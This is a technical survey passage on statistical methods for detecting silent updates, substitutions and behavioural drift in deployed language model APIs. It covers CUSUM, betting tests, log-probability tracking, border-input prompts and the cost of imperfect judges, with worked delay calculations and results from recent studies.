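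If the change could happen at any time, however late, the detection delay has no upper limit. Suppose a rule had a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting any change within d responses. If we divide the stream into blocks of d responses, the first false alarm can fall in only one block, so the probabilities of it falling in each block add up to at most 1%. There are infinitely many blocks, so some of these probabilities must be arbitrarily close to zero.

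If the change begins at the start of such a block, the probability of an alarm in that block is multiplied by no more than the largest possible likelihood ratio, as in the proof of the lower limit on delay. In the running example that ratio is 3^d, so the probability is still close to zero for a late enough block. False alarms in earlier blocks add at most 1%, so the rule cannot reach a 90% probability of an alarm by the end of the block, whatever the value of d.

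Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, proved that the delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the monitoring period. They achieved logarithmic growth with a CUSUM whose threshold rises with the logarithm of the number of scores. Their lower bound was far below the delays in their simulations, so it is a poor guide to how many responses are actually needed to detect a change.

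Saha and Ramdas instead give every possible starting point s a weight proportional to 1/[s(1 + ln s)²]. These weights add up to a finite number, so the weighted sum can cover an endless stream. Applied to the running example, they give the following approximate delays:

| When the change may begin | False-alarm guarantee | Delay in responses |
|---|---|---|
| At a known update | 1% over the lifetime | 66 |
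| At any of 1,000 points | 1% over the lifetime | 164 |
| At any of 10,000 points | 1% over the lifetime | 197 |
| At any time; begins at response 1,000 | 1% over the lifetime | 230 |
| At any time; begins at response 1,000,000 | 1% over the lifetime | 350 |
| At any time | average run length of at least one million | 197 (CUSUM) |

The growth is slow enough that a lifetime guarantee can be practical if a false alarm is very expensive. The guarantee is harder to give if the operator does not know the baseline failure rate. A stream that fails on 15% of responses from the start then also counts as unchanged, so the rule must have at least a 99% chance of never raising an alarm on it. A stream that changes to 15% after some healthy responses differs from that one only in its early part, so there is a nonzero chance that the rule will never detect the change. Saha and Ramdas point out that the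 average delay is therefore infinite, and they instead give limits on the delay that hold with high probability.

### An early application: auditing behavioural shift

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies testing by betting to language models. The test is meant for a company that fine-tunes its own model, and for a regulator who uses an API to check that a deployed model still behaves like the certified version. Both compare a baseline model with a current one.

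The test sends the same prompts to both models and scores each response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, looks for a difference between the two sets. If b is the baseline model's score and b′ the current model's, the bettor's money is multiplied by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.

If the models behave alike, the top line averages 1 and the bettor cannot expect to gain. The tolerance ε allows for small differences by limiting how far apart the average values of φ may be for any permitted network. Within this limit, the top line averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than e^ε. The network learns the form of the change, so the auditor does not have to specify it in advance.

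Richter and colleagues define an e-process by its average at each fixed time, which is too weak a condition for Ville's inequality to hold. For example, a quantity that equals 100 on one randomly chosen day out of 100, and zero on the others, averages 1 on each day but is certain to reach 100. Their test avoids this problem because each bet is fair or unfavourable given everything seen before it.

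The toxicity study removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each. With a 5% error limit and no tolerance, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 samples. Versions further from the original needed fewer samples.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks. Toxicity rose in all five versions, and one became more toxic than a deliberately uncensored model. When ε was set to the difference produced by changing only the sampling settings, the test detected the change in all five.

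The test's result can depend on how the auditor sets the tolerance, ε. The translation study compared Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and set ε to the difference that adding worked examples to the prompt made to Llama's translations. The test detected the switch in nearly all runs after 100 samples. This was an easy case, since Aya's average score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 0.30 against Llama's 0.17. With larger models from the same two families, the worked examples made a bigger difference, which raised ε, and the test did not detect the switch in 600 samples.

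The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Richter and colleagues compared their betting test with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, repeated after each batch. For two of the three models, the repeated test had a false positive rate of 8.3%, above the 5% limit, while the betting test stayed below the limit for all three. But each rate comes from only 24 runs, so 8.3% means two false alarms. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer the betting test than these rates.

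The method can miss a backdoor that ordinary prompts do not trigger. It also needs the old model's answers to the same prompts. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) replace this second stream of answers with a stored sample. They also extend the betting test to changes at an unknown time by using e-detectors, which control the average run length, the expected time before a false alarm.

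### Deciding whether to keep an update

Later work has focused on reducing the number of human labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) runs the old and new models on the same traffic. Where both give the same answer, the update has not affected correctness, so accuracy cannot fall by more than the rate of disagreement. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. When labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 when traffic was labelled at random. The guarantee does not cover open-ended text scored by a judge.

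*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether accuracy improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. A language model judges every prompt, and human labels correct its estimates. For small α, a single test needs about ln(1/α)/g draws, where g is the average growth in log evidence per draw and replaces the KL divergence in the running example's formula. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Balachandran's method needed on average 6.65 times as many labels as SOLD.

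A more accurate judge can increase the number of labels needed. Neyman allocation, a common way of choosing which prompts to label, rarely picks those on which the judge is confident. A label that contradicted the judge on one of these prompts would count so heavily that every bet has to stay small. In one simulated setting, the number of labels needed under Neyman allocation rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

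Agents that edit themselves face the same decision repeatedly. *PACE* (2026) compares a betting test with accepting every edit that appears to help. Of the edits accepted because they appeared to help, 33–53% were false improvements, depending on the setting. The betting test accepted none of these and kept the one real improvement.

### Announced, staged and silent updates

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure. The provider may still have an exact record of the change, so the right method depends on whether the person monitoring the model has access to that record.

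| Update | Provider | Outside user |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Test each instance from its own switch | Test from the switch if its time is certain |
| Staged | Test from the times in the rollout log | Spread the error over the rollout period |
| Silent | Test if the log records it; otherwise use CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts | Run CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts continuously |

For a provider, a staged update is a series of known updates, and the instances not yet updated can serve as a comparison. The provider should divide the lifetime error among all the instances it plans to update, not only those already updated. It can reserve half of each instance's share for effects that appear later, which delays detecting an immediate change by only ln 2/0.070, or about ten responses.

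An outside user knows exactly when an update takes effect only if they control the switch, for example by moving from one fixed snapshot to another. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of nine providers documented such snapshots, and only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their general model names. None disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request. If a user knows only that a rollout will last three days and scores 200 responses a day, there are 600 possible change points. If the user spreads a 1% error allowance over those points, the detection delay is about 157 responses once the changed instance answers all their requests.

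Providers and users both need a detection rule that runs continuously. A provider's log does not record every cause of change, since Xie also lists new groups of users, changing document collections and adversarial use. Users have to collect a baseline before anything changes, and the terms of service may make this harder. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside evaluation.

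## What to measure: scores from text, log probabilities and judges

Which updates count as changes depends on the score, which the rules described so far take as given. Xie recommends designing the measure and the monitor together, because a monitor can only check whether the chosen measure stays stable.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of responses using a function that measures how similar any two responses are, and describes two extreme choices of that function. One counts two responses as similar when both pass an automatic check, so the test can detect only a change in accuracy. The other counts them as similar only when they match word for word. The test can then detect any change in the distribution of responses, but it may need an enormous sample because long responses almost never repeat.

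The choice of measure also depends on the observer's access to the model. A provider can read the probability of every token. Some endpoints return the probabilities of a few likely tokens, while others return only text.

### Why identical requests give different answers

A monitor can't simply send the same prompt twice and raise an alarm if the answers differ, because most models choose their words partly at random. A model computes a number called a logit, z, for every token that could come next. It converts the logits into probabilities,

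P(i) = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ),

and draws a token from them. The temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. At low temperatures nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, and at temperature 0 the server simply picks that token.

Answers can vary even at temperature 0. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect how they carry out such sums. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded that nearly all endpoints give varying outputs mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, changes (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* adds that successive requests may go to different processors.

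The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response then follows from a different token. A monitor therefore has to compare distributions of responses, and its baseline has to include the ordinary variation of an unchanged instance. A baseline collected when traffic is light may not be valid when traffic is heavy.

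### Log probability tracking

A single sampled token shows only which option came up. Its log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1, also show how close the other options were. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses this extra information in a very cheap test:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Repeat this N times.
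2. Average each token's log probability over the N responses. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list.
3. Collect N more responses later and compute their averages in the same way.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two sets of averages over all n tokens seen: S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − āᵢ′|.
5. Shuffle the 2N responses into two random groups many times and recompute S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the value observed.

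This last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the old and new responses are interchangeable, so the real split should not stand out from the random ones.

Even the single-letter prompt "x" can detect an update made for, say, medical advice. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, as does quantization, which stores them at lower precision, so the effects reach prompts unrelated to the update's purpose. In the study's experiments, a 33-token prompt did only about one percentage point better than "x".

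To compare methods, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 slightly altered variants of a model. They fine-tuned some variants on 1 to 512 conversations, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only small added matrices. They made the others by removing some of the weights or adding random noise to them. They did this for five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants in total.

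The researchers tested each variant against its original 1,000 times, and each original against itself 1,000 times, with ten responses per prompt on each side. They compared log probability tracking with Gao and colleagues' test and with accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The AUC in the table is the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

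| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices, so ten new responses take ten hours to collect. The price difference is clear, but the confidence intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap. Log probability tracking has a clearer advantage for small changes. Its AUC stayed at 0.9 or above even when the researchers removed only one weight in 1,024. To reach that AUC, they had to remove one weight in 16 with the algebra questions and half the weights with model equality testing. LoRA was hard to detect with every method. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights only about one three-thousandth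 as far as a step of full fine-tuning.

A test with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. At the conventional 5% level, a test repeated every hour on an unchanged endpoint would raise more than one false alarm a day. With ten responses on each side, a valid p-value can't fall below about one in 92,000, however large the change, because twenty responses can be divided into two groups of ten in only 92,378 ways. An operator who wants fewer false alarms needs larger samples or a way to accumulate evidence from one test to the next, such as CUSUM, which the study suggests as a possible extension.

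The researchers used a different alarm rule to find the 37 suspected changes on 189 commercial endpoints. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly responses with the previous 24 and reported a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Each window covers a full day, so the daily cycle in server load should affect both about equally.

A threshold of twelve standard deviations would be extremely strict if S were normally distributed, but no one has shown that it is. Neighbouring values of S are also dependent, because their windows share most of their responses. Without assuming a distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most one check in 145 is that far above the mean, which would allow a false alarm every six days. The true rate was far lower, since the study found less than one suspected change per endpoint per year, but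 the rule has no proven average run length.

The researchers also could not confirm whether the alarms reflected real changes. They wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The method's main limitation is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) did. Providers can also withdraw this access or make it more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter.

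### Prompts with two tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* achieves similar sensitivity using only the first token of the response. Its method, B3IT, relies on "border inputs", which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

Take a prompt with two plausible first tokens whose logits differ by d. The probability of the first token is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)).

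Suppose the two tokens tie, so d = 0 and p = 50%, and an update then raises d to 0.01. This raises p to only 50.25% at temperature 1, but to 73% at temperature 0.01. A CUSUM with the textbook threshold of 13.8 would need about 1.1 million responses to detect the change at temperature 1, but only about 125 at temperature 0.01.

Low temperature helps only if there is a tie. If the first token leads by d = 1, the second token's probability at temperature 0.01 is about e^(−100), so in practice it will never appear, before or after the update.

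The paper's phase-transition theorem generalizes this example. The argument for two tokens is short. If an update changes d by a small amount δ, the probability p moves by about

δ × p(1 − p) / τ.

This is the signal. The noise is the standard deviation of a single response, √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the signal by the noise and squaring gives

SNR² = δ² × p(1 − p) / τ².

For small changes, half of this quantity is approximately the KL divergence per response, so it directly determines the speed of detection.

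As the temperature τ approaches zero, a tie keeps p(1 − p) at 1/4, so the ratio is δ²/(4τ²) and grows without limit. If one token leads by a gap Δ, p(1 − p) is approximately e^(−Δ/τ), which shrinks much faster than 1/τ² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. Lowering the temperature therefore makes tied prompts extremely sensitive and all other prompts useless.

The full theorem covers any number of tied tokens and a small change to any of the model's weights. It requires only that the update moves the tied logits relative to one another, which happens for almost every direction of change. The calculation assumes the shift is small compared with the temperature, so it explains why ties are sensitive but does not give exact detection rates near temperature 0.

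Exact ties between logits are common in practice, although they should almost never occur between real numbers, because computers round nearby logits to the same value. Variation in server load can also change which of two close logits is larger, and this randomness, which complicates other tests, helps supply prompts for this one.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three tries produce both 75% of the time. B3IT then collects 50 reference responses to each chosen prompt.

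The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in the reference responses but not the new ones, or the reverse. With only three new responses this gives far too many false alarms, since an unchanged two-way tie produces the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The experiments instead measured how far the token frequencies had moved, averaged over five prompts. For one prompt with a two-way tie that may collapse to a single token, the paper proves that no test using n responses on each side can bring the sum of the two error probabilities below 2^−(n+1). Getting that sum below one in a million takes at least 19 responses on each side.

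On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The next-best text-only method, model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints serving 78 models. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and paying for reasoning tokens where necessary. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid the model's reasoning, so they could not see the first token.

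A separate trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for an old 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The trial counted a change only if the distance from the reference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. This rule filters out brief disturbances, but it delays every alarm by at least four days and, like the 12-standard-deviation rule, has no proved false-alarm rate.

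The operator may also have to search for new border inputs after each confirmed change, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by using the same prompts for every endpoint, though they need many more requests.

### Tests that compare whole responses

Gao and colleagues' test compares the similarity of responses within each sample with their similarity across samples. Let y and y′ be two reference responses to a prompt and z and z′ two responses from the endpoint. If k measures similarity, the distance between the two distributions is

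E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

This is zero if the distributions are the same. For k, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses have the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token responses to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. It performed much worse on TinyChange, where most of the changes were smaller.

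In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints tested, which served four of Meta's Llama models, gave responses whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights. Responses from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Leshin and colleagues collect 800 very short responses at each check and compare their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) with those of a fixed baseline sample. In controlled trials, their system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next hourly check. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect. Because every comparison uses the same baseline, an unrepresentative baseline affects them all, and multiplying the evidence as if the comparisons were independent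 would overstate it.

An auditor with a copy of an open-weight model can test an endpoint's text using the copy's log probabilities. In the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, the auditor draws one response from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the endpoint's response among the local ones. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely. The test works even if the endpoint returns only text, but not if the model's weights are secret.

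Other tests use features that a person can interpret. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared word counts, sentiment, vocabulary and other features of texts from five older OpenAI models, applying a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each feature. Word count and sentiment separated the models well, while a readability score sometimes failed to. The study also mixed texts from two models and used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how predictable each text was. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the test detected a four-percentage-point difference in the share of texts from the second model but missed a one-point difference.

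Asking for a choice from a short list needs far fewer responses. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, study relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models and might substitute a cheaper one. They use five prompts, each asking for a choice from a set such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have different preferences even when asked to choose at random. An audit collects 50 responses to each prompt and compares them with 1,000 stored responses from a trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, gives a p-value pⱼ for each prompt. The audit combines the five in the statistic

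T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(1/2 − pⱼ)].

The tangent gives heavy weight to strong evidence from a single prompt. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, whereas the average of the five is about 0.4.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 recent models from ten families in all 240 combinations of claimed and substituted model. More than 99.5% of decisions were correct at 50 responses per prompt for the four claimed models whose results they broke down by sample size. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. At the 5% significance level, though, an auditor who repeats the audit on an honest relay should expect a false alarm about every 20 audits, or 5,000 requests.

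If a test relies on special prompts, a dishonest provider might recognise them and answer with the original model. Prompts that resemble ordinary traffic are harder to recognise.

### Sensitivity and meaning

The most sensitive tests detect changes that may not matter. Log probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it can't distinguish that from a change in serving software. One of the 37 suspected changes, at the provider Chutes, altered the returned tokens but not their probabilities. The study attributes it to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

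A larger statistical distance does not necessarily mean a larger loss of quality. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance between two endpoints and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.392). In some pairs, both endpoints failed nearly every problem, but one gave incorrect code and the other gave nonsense, so the distance was large although their accuracy was almost the same.

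Whether an alarm is false can depend on the purpose of the test. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but altered its instructions or settings. Moderate alterations, such as requiring answers in lower case or in JSON, caused an alarm in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. Minor alterations, such as a neutral system prompt, caused an alarm in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. These are false alarms for a customer who wants to know whether a relay has substituted the model, but correct detections of an update for an operator who counts the system prompt as part of the instance.

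*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) instead defines behavioural drift as unintended changes that can violate the application's expectations. A failure score fits this definition well. A harmless change of tokenizer doesn't affect it, and an operator can explain its alarms to customers. But it covers only the failures its designers anticipated. For example, a score based on whether code passes its tests may not change when an update makes the code insecure.

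An operator can make the score somewhat more detailed and still keep it easy to interpret. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *How Did the Model Change?*, tracked a confusion matrix, a table of how often a model gives each answer for each correct answer. The matrix can show that one kind of error has replaced another even if overall accuracy is the same. They found significant shifts in 12 of 36 applications of commercial prediction services between 2020 and 2021. For agents, the choice of tool may matter more than the wording of a reply. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore compares how often an endpoint chooses each tool on a fixed set of prompts. Two responses count as similar only if they answer the same prompt with the same choice, so rephrasing has no effect.

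When prompts are fixed, a change in the responses must come from the endpoint and not from its users. But fixed prompts miss failures that arise only when users start making new kinds of request. Scores from live traffic include these failures, though they can also rise when the instance has not changed.

The operator can use the sensitive and the meaningful scores together. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends using its cheap log-probability test to trigger a closer investigation. An alarm also gives an approximate change point, so the operator can treat the change as a known update and run the faster sequential test on the failure scores from then on. If the log-probability test raises many alarms, the operator has to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the tests that follow. The operator should still run CUSUM on the failure scores, because the log-probability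 test may miss a harmful change that does not affect its fixed prompts.

### What an imperfect judge costs

For code or arithmetic, a program can often check whether a response is a failure. Open-ended text usually needs a judge, which may be a person or another language model, and judges make mistakes.

Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it marks 90% of real failures as failures. Its specificity is 95%, so it wrongly marks 5% of good responses as failures. If the true failure rate is r, the judge reports a rate of

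0.90r + 0.05(1 − r).

A healthy instance with a true rate of 5% then appears to fail on 9.25% of responses, and a changed instance with a true rate of 15% appears to fail on 17.75%. The KL divergence becomes

0.1775 × ln(0.1775/0.0925) + 0.8225 × ln(0.8225/0.9075) = 0.035,

which is half the original 0.070. The expected delay with the textbook threshold doubles to about 397 responses. The two kinds of error do not contribute equally:

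| Judge | Reported rate before | Reported rate after | KL divergence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 5% | 15% | 0.070 | 197 |
| Misses 10% of failures | 4.5% | 13.5% | 0.063 | 220 |
| Wrongly fails 5% of good responses | 9.75% | 19.25% | 0.041 | 336 |
| Both errors | 9.25% | 17.75% | 0.035 | 397 |

Wrongly failing good responses does more harm because there are so many of them. On a healthy instance, the judge in the last row marks about nine in every hundred responses as failures, and more than half of these are good. If a person rechecked only the responses marked as failures and made no mistakes, the delay would fall from 397 responses to 220.

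The operator also has to set up CUSUM with the failure rates the judge reports, not the true rates. With the true rates, the total would start to drift upward at an apparent failure rate of 9.2%. A healthy instance that appears to fail on 9.25% of responses would be just above that threshold and would cause a false alarm roughly every 1,600 responses. Measuring the baseline with the same judge avoids this problem, even if nobody knows the judge's exact error rates.

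This works only while the judge's errors stay the same. An update might make answers longer or more confident, and the judge might then assess them differently even if their quality had not changed. A language model used as a judge can also be updated. If its specificity fell from 95% to 90%, the reported failure rate of a healthy instance would rise from 9.25% to 14%, enough to make a correctly configured CUSUM drift upward and usually raise a false alarm within a few thousand responses. An operator can check for changes in the judge by regularly having it assess the same stored responses, whose correct labels are known. Because the responses are fixed, any lasting shift in the verdicts must come from the judge.

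## Detecting a change whose form is unknown

If the failure rate rises from 5% to only 8%, the total of a CUSUM set up for a rise to 15% falls by 0.014 per response on average. It reaches the textbook threshold of 13.8 only through a chance cluster of failures, which takes about 8,000 responses on average. The total of a CUSUM set up for a rise to 8% would grow by 0.0081 per response and reach the threshold after about 1,710. With exact thresholds for an average run length of one million, the delays are about 3,000 and 1,000 responses, so the CUSUM set up for 15% still takes three times as long.

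The same thing happens with normally distributed scores. If the standard deviation is 1, the baseline mean is 0 and the operator assumes a new mean of μ₁ when it is actually μ, each score changes the total by μ₁(μ − μ₁/2) on average, which is negative whenever μ is less than half of μ₁. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) warn in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* that CUSUM can have almost no power against changes less than half the assumed size.

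Assuming too small a change is a less serious mistake than assuming too large a one. A CUSUM set up for 8% detects a rise to 15% in about 320 responses instead of 197. But it also cannot reliably detect rates below 6.4%, and it is slowest relative to the best rule for large changes, which do the most harm.

### Searching over every possible new rate

The generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR, replaces the assumed failure rate with whichever rate fits the recent scores best. For scores of 0 and 1, Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, give it as

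Gₙ = max over k ≤ n of (n − k + 1) × D(p̂ ‖ 0.05),

where p̂ is the observed failure rate from score k to score n and D is the KL divergence of that rate from the baseline. An operator who is only worried about rises ignores any stretch with a rate below 5%. Fifteen failures in the last 100 responses give 100 × 0.070 = 7.0. A rate of 8% over the last 2,000 responses gives 2,000 × 0.0081 = 16.2, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 13.8. The same statistic can thus detect a short, severe change or a long, mild one.

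Choosing the rate after seeing the scores makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For a single failure the best-fitting rate is 100%, which gives a ratio of 1/0.05 = 20. For a single success it is 5%, the lowest rate allowed, which gives a ratio of 1. On a healthy instance the average ratio is therefore

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95,

instead of the 1 that the proof of the false-alarm guarantee requires. With a threshold of 13.8, five failures in a row cause an alarm, whereas the CUSUM for 15% needs thirteen. A healthy instance produces five in a row about once every 3.4 million responses, so this one pattern uses up about 30% of the tolerated false alarms. The operator has to find a higher threshold by simulation or from a separate theoretical approximation.

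The amount of computation was long the other obstacle. The best starting point for the change can lie anywhere in the past, so after a million responses a direct search has to check a million candidates. Searching only the last w starting points reduces the work, but Xie and colleagues note that w must be at least as large as the expected detection delay. For a rise to 8%, that means checking at least 1,710 candidates for every new response.

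Romano and colleagues' algorithm, FOCuS, gets the exact answer much faster. For normally distributed scores with baseline mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it applies the CUSUM update to every possible new mean μ at once:

Qₙ(μ) = max{0, Qₙ₋₁(μ) + μ(Xₙ − μ/2)}.

Each candidate change point contributes one parabola in μ, and Qₙ is their maximum at each μ. A new score adds the same amount to every older parabola at a given μ, so a candidate that is not the best for any μ now never will be, and the algorithm can delete it. For example, when the change is a rise in failures, the best starting point is never a success, because dropping that success always strengthens the evidence.

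If the scores are independent, have a continuous distribution and have not changed, the expected number of candidates remaining for an upward change after n scores is at most ln(n) + 1, which is below 15 for a million scores. The program processes a million scores in less than a second on an ordinary computer. Kartzman and colleagues use a version for scores of 0 and 1, and *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) provides software in R and Python.

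In simulations with an average run length of one million, Romano and colleagues compared FOCuS with sets of ordinary CUSUMs, each tuned to a different size of change. A set of ten detected the change slightly faster than FOCuS when its true size matched one of the assumed sizes, but could be much slower when it fell between two of them. With a set of twenty, the differences were small except for changes outside the range covered. So the main benefit of FOCuS is not having to choose a range.

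The researchers also used records of processor use from Amazon's cloud servers to test a version that limits the influence of outliers. It produced 7 false detections, compared with 13 for a neural network designed for such data. It processed 3,000 observations in about 2 milliseconds, while the network took 4 minutes. The network was slightly quicker to detect real anomalies. The algorithm restarted after each detection with a higher threshold, so this trial provides little evidence about its average run length.

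### Averaging over possible changes

A mixture gives each possible new rate pⱼ a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the Shiryaev-Roberts statistics:

Rₙ = Σ wⱼ Rₙ(pⱼ).

On a healthy instance, each statistic rises by 1 per response on average, so their weighted average does too. A threshold of one million therefore still guarantees an average run length of at least one million responses, without simulation. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that using the largest statistic instead of the average would in general lose this guarantee.

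The cost is the same as for a weighted sum over possible change points: a weight of 1/2 adds at most ln 2 = 0.69 to the evidence required. An operator who gives equal weight to 8% and 15% gets these approximate delays:

| True new rate | Rule that knows the rate | CUSUM for 15% | Mixture of 8% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 197 | 197 | 207 |
| 10% | 669 | over 1,000 | 800 |
| 8% | 1,710 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

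Two components thus remove most of the damage from mistuning, at a cost of about ten responses when the original guess was right.

A wider range needs more components. Shin and colleagues space them so that the delay has a proven upper limit for every rate within the range. For rates from 7% to 30%, their formula replaces the 13.8 in the delay calculation with about 19.3. Allowing for chance variation, the worst-case average delay is at most about 313 responses for a rise to 15% and 2,670 for a rise to 8%. If the operator cannot name a range, the rule can add components for smaller and smaller changes over time. The computation per response then grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

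### Estimating the new rate as scores arrive

Xie and colleagues' window-limited CUSUM keeps a single running total but recalculates the assumed rate before each score:

Sₙ = max{0, Sₙ₋₁} + ln [f(Xₙ; p̂ₙ₋₁) / f₀(Xₙ)],

where p̂ₙ₋₁ is estimated from the w scores before Xₙ. The order matters. Since the estimate is fixed before the new score arrives, the average ratio on a healthy instance is still exactly 1:

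0.05 × (p̂/0.05) + 0.95 × [(1 − p̂)/0.95] = 1.

The bound e^b on the average run length therefore still holds, though it does not for the GLR. But the possible new rates must exclude the baseline, so the operator has to set a minimum, such as 7%.

Errors in the estimate slow detection. With d unknown parameters and an efficient estimator, the average gain per score falls from I to about

I − d/(2w).

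A short window makes the estimate noisy, while a long one takes longer to fill with scores from after the change. The best compromise depends on the change, which is unknown. Xie and colleagues' formula for it, w ≈ √(d ln γ / 2) / I, gives a window of 37 responses for a rise to 15% and 325 for a rise to 8%.

A window that is too short does more harm than one that is too long. With a minimum rate of 7%, a window of 37 reduces the average gain after a rise to 15% from 0.070 to 0.058, which is tolerable. After a rise to 8%, it reduces the gain by two thirds, from 0.0081 to 0.0027. A window of 325 would still detect the rise to 15% in roughly 275 responses. Xie and colleagues suggest running several windows in parallel and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. With five windows, adding ln 5 = 1.6 to the threshold preserves the guarantee.

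For a single failure rate, a small mixture is simpler than the running estimate and at least as good. The running estimate is more useful when a change could affect many parameters, because a mixture would then need a component for every combination of their values.

### The price of unknown parameters

No method can avoid some loss. Halme, Veeravalli and Koivunen (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator*, quote a lower bound for d unknown parameters. For any rule with an average run length of at least γ, the largest value of

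(KL divergence) × (worst-case delay)

over all the possible changes is at least

ln γ + (d/2) ln ln γ + a constant.

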